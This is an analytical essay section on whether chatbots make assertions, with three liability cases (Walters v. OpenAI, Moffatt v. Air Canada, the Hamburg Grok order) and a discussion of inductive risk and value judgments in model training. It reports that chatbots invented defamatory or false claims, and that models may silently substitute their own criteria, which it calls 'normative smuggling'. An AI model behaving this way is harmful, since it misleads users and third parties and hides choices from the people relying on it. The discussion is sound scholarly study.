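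Butlin and Viebahn argue that a base model's outputs don't have the function of being true. A base model learns only to predict text, so the function of its outputs is at most to be probable. If developers train the model further for correctness, or for staying faithful to its sources, its outputs may acquire the function of being true.

If Butlin and Viebahn are right, a model can't be truthful until somebody has tuned it, and a false sentence from a base model isn't a malfunction. Critics of safety tuning assume instead that a truthful instrument exists first and that tuning then corrupts it.

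A critic could accept this and argue for keeping only the tuning for correctness. That position is coherent, but the critic would have to give up the idea that the untuned model is the neutral starting point. People would also have to decide which answers count as correct when they build the training examples.

Another possible reply is that things can acquire functions through use, as a flat stone does when a family keeps it for a doorstop. If people kept a base model running because its continuations were often informative, those outputs might come to have a descriptive function without any tuning. But this has little bearing on the chatbots people argue about, since developers have tuned all of those to answer questions.

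The second requirement, liability to sanction, has three parts. Listeners must keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Chatbots meet the first part because users learn which ones to trust. Some may meet the second, since human ratings shape them during training. But Butlin and Viebahn think current chatbots fail the third, because nothing is good or bad for them.

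Butlin and Viebahn give the example of a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After a certain number of complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People therefore keep track of its accuracy, and it responds when they lose confidence in it. Still, nobody would say that the thermometer asserts that it is 20 degrees, or that pressing the button punishes it, because it has no interests that could be harmed. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that to have interests, a system would probably need to be conscious or to care about something in itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

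Williams and Bayne answer that the thermometer lacks much more than interests. It can't explain its readings, defend them or switch to telling a story, and it doesn't understand temperature. If engineers added these abilities one at a time, the intuition that it asserts nothing would weaken. That seems right, but the added abilities wouldn't turn the button into a punishment either. The remaining dispute is whether answering for a claim requires having something to lose. In ordinary life it usually does, which is partly why people discount anonymous tips. When users stop trusting ChatGPT, OpenAI is the one that loses something.

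### Spokespeople, props and toddlers

The philosopher Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that machines speak for other people. Williams and Bayne retell Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. The daughter says the words, but the father makes the request and is responsible for it. An assertion that one party makes through another in this way, such as through a spokesperson, is called a proxy assertion. Nickel held that responsibility for a machine's speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

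One difficulty for the proxy view is that the father knew what his daughter would say, while nobody at OpenAI has read the sentence ChatGPT is about to write. The view works better when an organization endorses everything a system produces, as a police department might if it let an AI system issue traffic fines. Butlin and Viebahn also object that a proxy who reads out a script is only a conduit, and chatbots do far more than read scripts. A proxy who chooses the words, such as an ambassador, makes claims about what the government thinks, and so needs all the abilities that chatbots may lack.

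These objections count more against the idea that a company means each sentence its chatbot writes than against the idea that the company is answerable for those sentences. Newspaper owners, for example, are answerable for articles they never read, because they chose to publish a newspaper.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr thinks that companies can't answer for what their chatbots say. When a self-driving car kills someone, there may be nobody to blame, because nobody controlled or could have foreseen what the car did. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Löhr argues that speech creates a different gap, because speakers have obligations to the particular people they speak to. If I tell you that the bank is open on Sunday, I am answerable to you for whether that is true. Users who miss a film because a chatbot gave them the wrong time likewise have a complaint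 against the chatbot, since it told them the time. For Löhr, either chatbots don't really speak, which leaves us with no vocabulary for what they do, or we have to widen our idea of responsibility to include them, and Löhr prefers the second option.

The gap seems smaller than Löhr suggests, because companies can have obligations to particular people too. A cinema that prints the wrong time on a ticket owes something to whoever bought that ticket. A chatbot also gives up nothing by apologizing, and a user who missed the film would probably prefer a refund.

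*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, in which the text is a prop and the chatbot is a fictional character. Most theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, because the chatbot has no intention to communicate and follows no social conventions. Mallory uses the idea of make-believe to explain how people can still learn from that output.

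Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a therapist by turning patients' remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she typed. He took this as a sign of delusion, but Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. A listener who hears that the town of Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot has to imagine a boot, but learns where a real town is. Mallory describes pocket calculators similarly. No programmer wrote the particular answer a calculator displays, and the calculator doesn't know what a number is. Users treat the marks on the screen as an answer, and they gain knowledge because the marks reliably match the correct result.

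Williams and Bayne object that this leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. Mallory accepts that chatbots are just more convincing props. Another worry is that much chatbot use doesn't look like a game. A parent who asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish child isn't obviously pretending anything.

Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots proto-assert, meaning that they do part of what asserting involves. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today has done part of what an adult does in saying "I went to the zoo". She understands some of the words, has a shaky idea of what her listener knows, and can take correction. Williams and Bayne think it is a mistake to ask for the exact day a child starts to assert, just as it would be for walking. Chatbots also have only some features of asserters, though not the same ones as toddlers. For instance,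 they are much better at defending a claim. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel disagree, and hold that nobody can partly assert something any more than they can partly promise it.

Proto-assertion is a plausible description of what chatbots do, but it is less helpful for assigning responsibility. Adults make allowances for a toddler's mistakes and don't rely on what she says, whereas companies sell access to chatbots on the basis of their answers.

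In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili declines to pick one definition of assertion. Machine output satisfies different definitions to different degrees, which would explain why people feel both that chatbots assert things and that they don't. Among the theories above, for example, chatbots do fairly well by Brandom's standard of defending one's claims, much worse by Peirce's standard of liability to penalties, and doubtfully by Grice's. Pluralism makes sense of the disagreement, but someone whom a chatbot has falsely called a criminal still needs to know who answers for the claim.

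### What each view means for the neutral-tool claim

If chatbots assert things, even partly, norms of assertion apply to their answers. It makes sense to ask whether an answer has enough evidence behind it and whether the system will defend or withdraw it. These norms don't commit the system to a political side, since a witness can meet all of them without favouring anyone. Critics of safety tuning could therefore ask for a neutral witness instead of a neutral tool. The truth-seeking principle in Trump's order comes close to describing one. But the critics would still have to explain what neutrality requires of something that makes claims.

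If a chatbot speaks for its maker, then OpenAI and Google are telling people every day what caused wars and which medicines are safe. The premise that developers should add no values becomes a demand that companies keep their politics out of their factual claims. This is a reasonable demand, and people make the same one of official statisticians. Leaving the model alone would not satisfy it, because the company would still be publishing whatever its training text made likely. This view also raises the question of whether a government may tell a company what to say, which lawyers had already fought over with search engines.

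The view that a chatbot is only an instrument suits the neutral-tool claim best, since an instrument makes no claims and so can't make partisan ones. But people still choose an instrument's standards of accuracy. The maker of a clinical thermometer decides how large an error to tolerate and at what temperature the fever light comes on. Similarly, a chatbot's developer decides which sources to trust and which answers to reward as correct. Mallory, whose account is the closest to this view, says that whether to trust a particular chatbot depends on things like its design and training data. The developer decides those too. Calling the chatbot an instrument therefore shifts attention from a speaker's honesty to a manufacturer's choices, which a buyer can fairly ask about.

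### Drafting and answering

People use chatbots to write things for them as well as to answer questions, and the difference matters a good deal for responsibility.

When a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter complaining about a broken boiler, they read the draft, change it if necessary and send it under their own name. The tenant is the one asserting that the boiler is broken, and the landlord will hold them to it. The chatbot is like a speechwriter, who does not assert what the senator says. Butlin and Viebahn also recognize this use, in which an AI system generates proxy assertions for a human. The neutral-tool claim is most convincing here, because a person has chosen the message and will answer for it.

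A chatbot can draft a message for a user or answer the user's question, and a simple way to tell the two tasks apart is to ask who is meant to believe the result. With a draft, it is usually some third person. But a tenant who asks whether the law obliges the landlord to repair the boiler has no message to send yet. The tenant is the one meant to believe the answer, and is misled if it is false.

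Many requests mix the two. Suppose the tenant asks for a letter that cites the relevant law, and the chatbot invents a statute. The landlord will see a false claim by the tenant, while the tenant will see a wrong answer from the chatbot about the law. On MacFarlane's account of deferring to a source, a tenant who says "the chatbot told me so" is trying to pass on the landlord's challenge, which works only if someone else will answer it.

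A chatbot resembles a printing press in that it will write for any side, but it can't change its factual answers to suit each side. If it told supporters of both sides in a referendum that the facts were with them, it would give at least one side a false answer.

### What courts have decided

Courts have had to decide who is liable for a false statement without first settling on a theory of assertion. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from the foundation. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found within 90 minutes that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

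A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, sets out the three grounds, any of which would have been enough:

- Meaning: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output to state "actual facts" about Walters.
- Fault: Walters did not show that OpenAI had been negligent, or that it had met the stricter "actual malice" standard that applies to public figures.
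- Damages: Walters could not show any loss that the law would compensate.

The ground about meaning comes closest to the philosophers' question, because it concerns whether the output had the force of a factual claim. The court looked at the reader, Riehl, who knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce fiction, had seen repeated warnings, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's training data ended. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's case note, adds that Riehl admitted he had not believed the output. This reasoning does not depend on whether ChatGPT understands words or has intentions, so most of the philosophical objections to chatbot assertion would have made no difference to the case.

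Walters had argued that warnings shouldn't count for so much. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes a brief in which he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who prefaces each story with "I don't know if this is true or not, but". The comparison is a good one, since a newspaper could hardly escape libel law by printing a notice on every page that some of its stories may be false. But Riehl was an unusually wary reader, and the ruling would be much harder to accept if the reader had been a stranger who had never heard of Walters and believed the output.

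Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a product it knew would make mistakes. The court replied that this would make the company liable for every error, however careful it had been. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the order at length. The judge found that Walters had offered no evidence of what "a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position" would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and Walters did not rebut this. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

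The court held OpenAI to the standard of a "reasonable publisher", and OpenAI met that standard on the evidence. The court didn't treat ChatGPT as Riehl's writing tool, and nobody suggested that Riehl had defamed Walters by asking a question. Goldman, a law professor who thought the lawsuit should never have gone ahead, warned that courts may end up judging the largest company by an industry standard that the company itself sets.

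The importance of warnings is in tension with the government's demand for truthful models. In terms of service quoted by the think tank AEI, OpenAI tells users not to treat its output as their only source of factual information and to check it for accuracy. A vendor can promise a federal agency reasonable efforts at accuracy and still warn users about errors. But the more confidently a company advertises truthful answers, the harder it is to argue that no reasonable reader would take them as fact. Tedone similarly argues that users will be more inclined to believe chatbots as they come to rely on them at work and at home.

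The airline lost *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

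British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected this. It said the airline was in effect calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, when it was simply part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no details of how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model, but this didn't affect the result.

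In September 2025, a regional court in Hamburg issued an interim order against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok. Grok had posted from its own X account that Campact, a German campaign group funded by donations, received taxpayer money. The court treated the post as a factual claim and held xAI answerable because the company had made the statement its own by letting it appear on Grok's account. German courts can order a company to stop without proof of fault. Because this decision was quick and provisional, it carries less weight than a judgment after a full hearing.

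The Hamburg court's reasoning is close to proxy assertion, because the court counted the sentence as xAI's without requiring that anyone there had composed it. The Canadian tribunal reached a similar result on the simpler ground that a business is responsible for what is on its website, whether or not anyone there meant it. Neither decision proves that companies literally assert what their chatbots write, because the law can impose liability without an assertion, just as it makes owners pay when a loose shop sign falls on somebody. But both bodies found a responsible party despite the philosophers' worry that a chatbot's statements have no speaker.

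The different outcomes depended more on the audience and the type of claim than on the machines. Riehl doubted what he read, and nobody lost anything. Moffatt relied on the answer and paid too much for a ticket, and Grok's post was public. In all three cases the person who asked the chatbot was part of the audience, so the idea that the user is responsible fits none of them. What users know can still affect whether a company is liable, as it did in Georgia.

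English law remained unsettled in July 2026, when Tedone described the question of who publishes an AI-generated statement as one of the hardest in the area. A claimant in England must also show serious harm to their reputation, which would be difficult if the only reader didn't believe the statement. Chatbots add a complication because they write a new answer for each user. A newspaper prints the same libel in every copy, and the claimant can produce a copy in court. If a chatbot gives ten thousand people the same false story in private conversations, each in slightly different words, the victim may never learn how many people have read it.

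## Whether factual claims can be free of value judgments

Anyone responsible for a claim must decide how much evidence is enough before making it. A newspaper with a single anonymous source can print the story, wait for another source, or print it with a warning. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether evidence alone can settle such decisions or moral judgments are also needed. The case against safety tuning depends on the answer, because one of its premises is that a model's factual claims are free of value judgments before tuning.

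### The value-free ideal

Values affect science in some obvious ways. Governments pay for cancer research because people want to live, and ethics boards forbid experiments that would injure the subjects. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) looked at several arguments of this kind, including that scientists are human and have preferences, and found them weak. People choose a problem before they start solving it, and a scientist whose preferences distort the results is doing the job badly.

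Defenders of value-free science therefore make a narrower claim. Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers separated the context of discovery from the context of justification, where only reason and evidence should count. They hoped this would keep science above the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s.

In its careful form, the value-free ideal is that only epistemic values, those that serve the search for truth, may guide the step from evidence to conclusion. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the usual list: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. The ideal excludes non-epistemic values, whether moral, political, social or commercial, from the inference itself.

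The ideal of value-free science has to allow some values because data are always consistent with more than one conclusion. A thousand sightings of white swans are consistent with all swans being white, and also with all swans being white except in Australia. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson borrows the phrase "Dragnet objectivity" for the hope of drawing conclusions from data without any values, after the detective in the television show *Dragnet* who wanted just the facts.

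Under the value-free ideal, developers could train a chatbot for accuracy and consistency but not for kindness, patriotism or profit. Many critics of safety tuning probably want something like this. The ideal describes how inference could and should work, so examples of biased scientists or careless companies don't refute it. A successful objection has to show that even a perfect inquirer would need non-epistemic values.

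### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Rudner argues from it as follows:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, morally, a mistake would be.
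5. Therefore, making value judgments is part of a scientist's job.

We want very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. Weaker evidence is enough to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how probable the Manhattan Project scientists needed it to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that probability was high enough.

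The argument is about what a scientist's job requires, not what scientists think about while doing it. A technician who always tests at the 5 per cent significance level may never think about ethics, but the level determines how often the technician risks a certain kind of error. According to a statistics textbook that Rudner quotes, there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels. A technician who follows custom is still using some balance of risks, which may be more suitable for testing buckles than for testing drugs.

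The premise about moral seriousness is easier to challenge than the premise about verification, which is hard to deny for claims about the world. Someone who wanted only to collect truths could weigh error against ignorance without considering anyone's welfare. That may work for a private inquirer, but it is a poor policy for someone whose listeners will act on what they hear. Johnson cites Douglas's later argument that because scientists speak with authority, they have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent.

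Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* revived Rudner's argument in 2000 and extended it to earlier stages of research, using studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. In one study, researchers dosed rats for two years and then examined slides of their livers. Three groups of experts later read the slides and got different results because they applied different standards for what counts as a cancerous lesion. A strict standard avoids false alarms, but it misses some real cancers and makes dioxin look safer. The pathologist has to balance these two kinds of error before anyone has a number to put into a calculation.

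People who write and rate a chatbot's training examples make similar judgments. When a rater has to mark an answer about an uncertain side effect as correct or incorrect, the choice reflects which mistake the rater thinks would be worse. The model is then trained on that mark, usually without any record of the rater's doubt.

### How sure is sure enough

A speaker can calculate how confident they need to be before making a claim. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, F the harm of making it if it is false, and S the harm of withholding it if it is true. Withholding includes hedging so heavily that the listener learns nothing. Assume that stating a truth and withholding a falsehood do no harm.

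- Speaking goes wrong only if the claim is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
- Withholding goes wrong only if the claim is true, so its expected cost is p × S.
- Speaking is better when (1 − p) × F < p × S. Rearranging gives F < p × (F + S), and therefore **p > F / (F + S)**.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Suppose a system is 80 per cent sure of something, and count S as 1.

| Cost of a false claim | Confidence needed | Expected cost of speaking | Expected cost of withholding | Better choice |
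|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as S | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Speak |
| 4 times S | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| 9 times S | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 | Hedge |

The case where both mistakes are equally bad might be a question about whether a museum opens on Mondays, since either mistake would spoil an afternoon. The case where a false claim is nine times as bad as the other mistake might be a question about whether two medicines are safe together. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, so it can't by itself explain why the system should answer one question plainly and hedge on the other.

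An AI system could avoid case-by-case judgments by using the same confidence threshold for every claim, such as 95 per cent. But that threshold implies that a false claim is always 19 times as bad as a withheld truth. A chatbot that used it would be far too cautious when answering questions about museums, and might still not be cautious enough about medicines.

The formula also doesn't specify whose interests count. ChatGPT falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement, though he had never asked it anything. A company worried about libel might set F very high for claims about living people. This would protect those people and the company, but it would also make the model less useful to someone checking a politician's record.

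The same trade-off arises in training language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that base models would make factual errors even if their training text contained none. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a base model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could train a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, but the tests that developers use discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

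With that kind of marking, a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, so F and the threshold are both zero, and the best strategy is always to guess. A developer who optimizes a model for these tests without choosing a penalty for errors has in effect set that penalty at zero, although hardly anyone believes that false statements are harmless.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in tests. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above t. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. This is the formula derived above, with F as the penalty and S as the one point a model gives up by not answering.

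"Why Language Models Hallucinate" says that the penalty for a wrong answer might ideally reflect real-world harms, but that this is impractical because harms vary with the problem, the application and the users. It proposes stating the penalty in the test's instructions, even if the choice is somewhat arbitrary. This makes the test fair because a model can adapt to whatever penalty is stated. But ordinary users don't state a penalty when they ask questions, so somebody has to choose a default for them.

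The choice of how confident a model must be before it reports a claim need not be partisan. If a model needed 90 per cent confidence to report a scandal in one party and 60 per cent for the other, it would favour a side even if each report were reasonable on its own. A developer can prevent this by using the same threshold for both. Treating errors about either party as equally bad is a value judgment, but people on both sides can accept it. Whether training for truthfulness can produce a political lean in some other way is an empirical question.

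### Reporting the odds instead

The best-known reply to Rudner is Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), which rejects the premise that scientists accept hypotheses. Jeffrey agrees that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, but concludes that scientists should therefore assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave decisions to the people who have to make them.

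Jeffrey's example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify what the vaccine is for. A doctor may want to inoculate children with it and a vet may want to inoculate pet monkeys, and the evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. A scientist who only accepts or rejects the hypothesis will therefore give one of them the wrong answer. Choosing the stricter standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet. But if the scientist reports a probability, both can use it, since each can combine it with their own view of how bad a mistake would be.

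The calculation above supports this division of labour. Because p doesn't depend on F or S, the system could supply p and the user could supply F and S. The values would then come from the user, which is almost exactly what the neutral-tool claim requires.

Rudner had already considered this idea. He replied that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.8, and that accepting this one also takes value judgments. Jeffrey answered that it isn't a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including those about probabilities. Scientists can have a degree of confidence without accepting a statement about it, much as a person can be hungry without concluding that they are.

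Jeffrey's answer works for private thought but less well for speech. Someone who publishes a figure of 80 per cent has made an assertion that other people will rely on, and had to decide when to stop checking it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, similarly defends Rudner's conclusion about scientists who advise governments by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. Such advisers also have to choose between a single figure, a range and a word like "likely", and each can mislead differently.

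Still, reporting probabilities reduces the value judgments involved. If it rains on about 80 per cent of the days for which a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, people can use the forecasts without knowing the forecaster's values. Jeffrey did not think his proposal was fully satisfactory. He noted that it needs a theory of how evidence fixes probabilities, and that textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them probabilities.

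A chatbot could follow Jeffrey and give probabilities on narrow questions, such as whether it will rain or whether a drug will pass its next trial. This would work less well for a question about the causes of the First World War, because the answer might contain thirty claims, and a probability beside each would make it unreadable. Kalai and colleagues give a comic example of the style, in which a speaker is "1/365 certain" that somebody's birthday is March 7th. The developer also has to decide which claims the answer should include, a problem of relevance that search engines share.

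Even a number can influence people more than its makers intend. Johnson discusses COMPAS, a program that US judges use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker describes the score as a first step and leaves interpretation to the people handling the case, much as Jeffrey would want. But Johnson cites evidence that such scores sway judges' rulings and often widen sentencing gaps for people from marginalized groups. Similarly, a chatbot's users may well treat "70 per cent likely" as a yes.

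Johnson's main answer to Jeffrey is that most machine-learning programs classify things, and often act on the classification, rather than only reporting probabilities. A self-driving car has to brake or keep going, so it can't just report an 80 per cent chance of a pedestrian ahead. An AI agent that has to delete a file or keep it also can't just report a probability.

However, chatbots have an advantage over the scientists Jeffrey was writing about. He allowed that a scientist could instead make a separate decision for each use, which is impossible for someone writing a textbook but easy in a conversation. If a user asks whether a mushroom is edible, a chatbot can ask whether they are writing a school essay or planning to eat it. The probability that it is edible is the same in both cases, but saying "yes" requires far more confidence if the user plans to eat it. Much of the value judgment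 then comes from the user.

This has limits because users often don't explain why they are asking, so the developer's default applies. Users also can't always speak for the people a mistake would harm. Someone who asks whether a neighbour has a criminal record may not mind a false positive, even though it would harm the neighbour.

### Is machine learning value-laden in principle?

Johnson makes a more ambitious argument than Rudner's. She grants that values enter through the data and through commercial pressure on engineers, but she thinks that even a superhuman engineer, immune to such pressure, could not build a value-free algorithm.

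Part of her case is inductive risk. A program that recognizes human shapes could be acceptable for switching on office lights if it were right 70 per cent of the time, but in a self-driving car it would need to be nearly perfect. So nobody can judge whether the program is accurate enough without considering what it is for.

She also argues, following the philosopher Helen Longino, that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic values from other values. Kuhn's list includes consistency with accepted theories. Longino points out that if those theories ignored women, preferring consistency helps to preserve the neglect, whereas preferring novelty would challenge it. Choosing between consistency and novelty therefore requires a reason, which may be social or political.

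Johnson adds that even a sincere preference for simplicity can reflect a society's values. US regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, because the trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, research on driving found that doctors were prescribing many women nearly twice as much as they should take. Johnson attributes the simplification of using the male body as the standard to a society that already treated men as the default.

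The example shows that social assumptions can enter research unnoticed, but a defender of the value-free ideal can also cite it in support. The assumption that men and women process the drug alike was false, and better evidence corrected it. It took concern for women's safety to prompt the inquiry, but accuracy, an epistemic value, was enough to identify the error.

In *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025), Sterkenburg argues that some of Johnson's steps are too quick. Johnson reasons that data alone never determine a conclusion, so engineers need further assumptions, and that these bring in non-epistemic values. Sterkenburg replies that the assumptions can be ordinary beliefs about the subject. For example, a chemist can generalize from a sample of a salt because of a belief that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form, which is a belief about crystals and not a political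 one.

Johnson also links her argument to David Hume's problem of induction, that nothing seems to guarantee the future will resemble the past. Sterkenburg points out that if evidence can't provide that guarantee, moral values can't either, or they would have solved Hume's problem. So a gap in the justification doesn't show that moral values fill it. Some general rules for learning from data also have mathematical justifications that an engineer can rely on in any society.

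Sterkenburg nevertheless concludes that value-laden judgments are inevitable in practice. His example is an early neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They based its design on the fact that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere. But the training method couldn't work with a simple count of mistakes, so they used a different measure of error that was easier to optimize. They also had to decide that zip codes on mail passing through Buffalo, New York, were representative enough of people's handwriting.

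Many of the non-epistemic reasons Sterkenburg finds are matters of convenience, such as keeping a calculation manageable, and he leaves open whether to group these with moral and social values. Critics of "woke AI" generally do not object to such reasons. But the measure of error also determines which mistakes training penalizes most, and moral and social values can easily influence that choice. Sterkenburg sets aside the argument from inductive risk, though he notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest of this kind. It is also more useful than his own argument for chatbots, because it concerns a particular decision that a developer has to make.

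Johnson infers that since algorithms can't be value-free, it can't be true that they ought to be. That is correct if the demand is for perfection, but surgeons are right to keep trying to make an operating theatre sterile even though they can't fully succeed. A critic of safety tuning could make the weaker demand that developers minimize non-epistemic values and disclose those that remain, and Johnson's argument doesn't rule this out.

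### Words that already contain a judgment

Inductive risk exists because evidence is incomplete. Wording causes a different problem, which would remain even if a model knew every relevant fact.

Suppose every household's income doubles while prices stay the same. If "poverty" means being unable to afford a fixed set of necessities, poverty falls. If it means having less than 60 per cent of the median income, poverty doesn't change, because the median has doubled too. Anyone who reports that poverty fell has taken a view on whether being poor means going without necessities or falling too far behind other people, and more data on incomes can't settle that question.

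The philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claims" for empirical claims in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a value judgment. A typical example is "Long commutes reduce well-being." Researchers can test this by surveying commuters, but first they have to decide whether well-being consists of pleasure, satisfaction with life or something else that makes a life go well. Alexandrova recommends stating such assumptions openly rather than no longer making mixed claims.

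Calling an attack "terrorism" both describes and condemns it. People disagree about whether a government can commit terrorism and whether an attack on soldiers counts. Two AI systems could give the same account of who planted a bomb, how many people died and what the bombers wanted, and still differ on whether to use the word. Avoiding it doesn't guarantee neutrality, since some readers will think that calling the bombers "militants" excuses murder.

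A mixed claim can be true and uncontroversial. "Cruelty to children damages their health" contains the moral term "cruelty", but no political party would object to the claim. The problem arises when people who agree on the facts would define the moral term differently, and the AI's answer doesn't indicate this.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe how a model can settle on one meaning when a user's question contains a term with several legitimate meanings. Training has rewarded answers that sound helpful and decisive, which may push the model towards a familiar meaning. The model then answers as though that were the only one, so the user doesn't learn that there was a choice.

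Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks a model which of several applicants is the most qualified. "Qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or how well someone works with colleagues. The model may use one of these, or a proxy for it, and return a name, so the assessment seems objective to the manager. The researchers call this normative smuggling, because the model's criteria replace the manager's own while looking like neutral facts.

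In 2023 a new Iowa law prohibited school library books containing "sex acts", and one school district used ChatGPT to find them. The Bible is an obvious borderline case, which a yes-or-no answer would hide. In a US insurance dispute, a judge asked a chatbot whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". It said yes, though other prompts produced the opposite answer. The court had to decide what the word meant, and a confident answer did not show that its meaning was disputed.

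Even the instruction to be unbiased needs interpreting. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research in which models told to give unbiased answers tended to ignore differences between groups, even where a plausible idea of fairness would take those differences into account. Treating everyone identically is a respectable view of fairness, but not the only one. An agency that tells a model to be objective may therefore get a particular interpretation of objectivity that it didn't ask for.

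People settle the meaning of ambiguous words all the time too, and models often have to do so to be of any use. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models deserve special concern because they answer so many people, users tend to treat the reply as final, and there is usually no procedure for appeal. Their paper is conceptual, so its examples show that the problem occurs but not how often. They also acknowledge that some chatbots increasingly offer alternatives, at least when users ask them to rewrite something.

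The simplest remedy is for the model to name the definition it uses. "The share of households below the official poverty line fell" is much closer to a plain factual claim than "poverty fell", and a reader who disagrees with that definition knows what to dispute. If the choice of definition would reverse the answer, the model can give both results or ask which definition the user means. Most users don't need a list of theories of poverty with every answer, and it would be tiresome.

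### What the argument leaves alone

None of this makes truth depend on anyone's values. A batch of vaccine either contains active virus or it doesn't, however harmful a mistake would be. Raising F changes how sure a speaker should be before calling the vaccine safe, but it doesn't change the probability that it is safe. A developer who trains a model to treat a claim as less likely because the claim is unwelcome has confused the two. Inductive risk doesn't justify that, or the historical errors that Google's image generator made.

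The argument also doesn't apply to many refusals. When a chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, the worry is that its explanation would be correct. That kind of safety tuning has to be justified by what people might do with accurate information.

Inductive risk hardly matters for arithmetic. Seven times eight is 56, and no one has a reason to hedge, however serious they think a mistake would be. The same is true of a theorem whose proof a computer has checked. Inductive risk matters almost as little for settled facts about the world. If a claim has a 0.9999 probability of being true, silence is the better choice only if making a false claim is more than 9,999 times as bad as withholding a true one. A developer can train a model to say that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 without taking a position on any moral question.

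Somebody still has to judge which facts are settled. This is trivial for the date of a battle and easy for the claim that vaccines don't cause autism, even though some people angrily dispute it. It is much harder for the disputed effect of a minimum wage on employment. If a model presents one side of that dispute as established, it treats the evidence as strong enough to settle the question, and the developer can't defend that threshold with the evidence alone.

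## What the dispute over search engine neutrality established

Even a chatbot that got every fact right would have to leave most facts out. Search companies faced this problem first. People can't read the whole web, so search companies have to decide which pages to list first. Website owners, regulators and scholars have argued for more than twenty years about whether a search engine can do this neutrally.

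### How a shopping site's fall became a legal case

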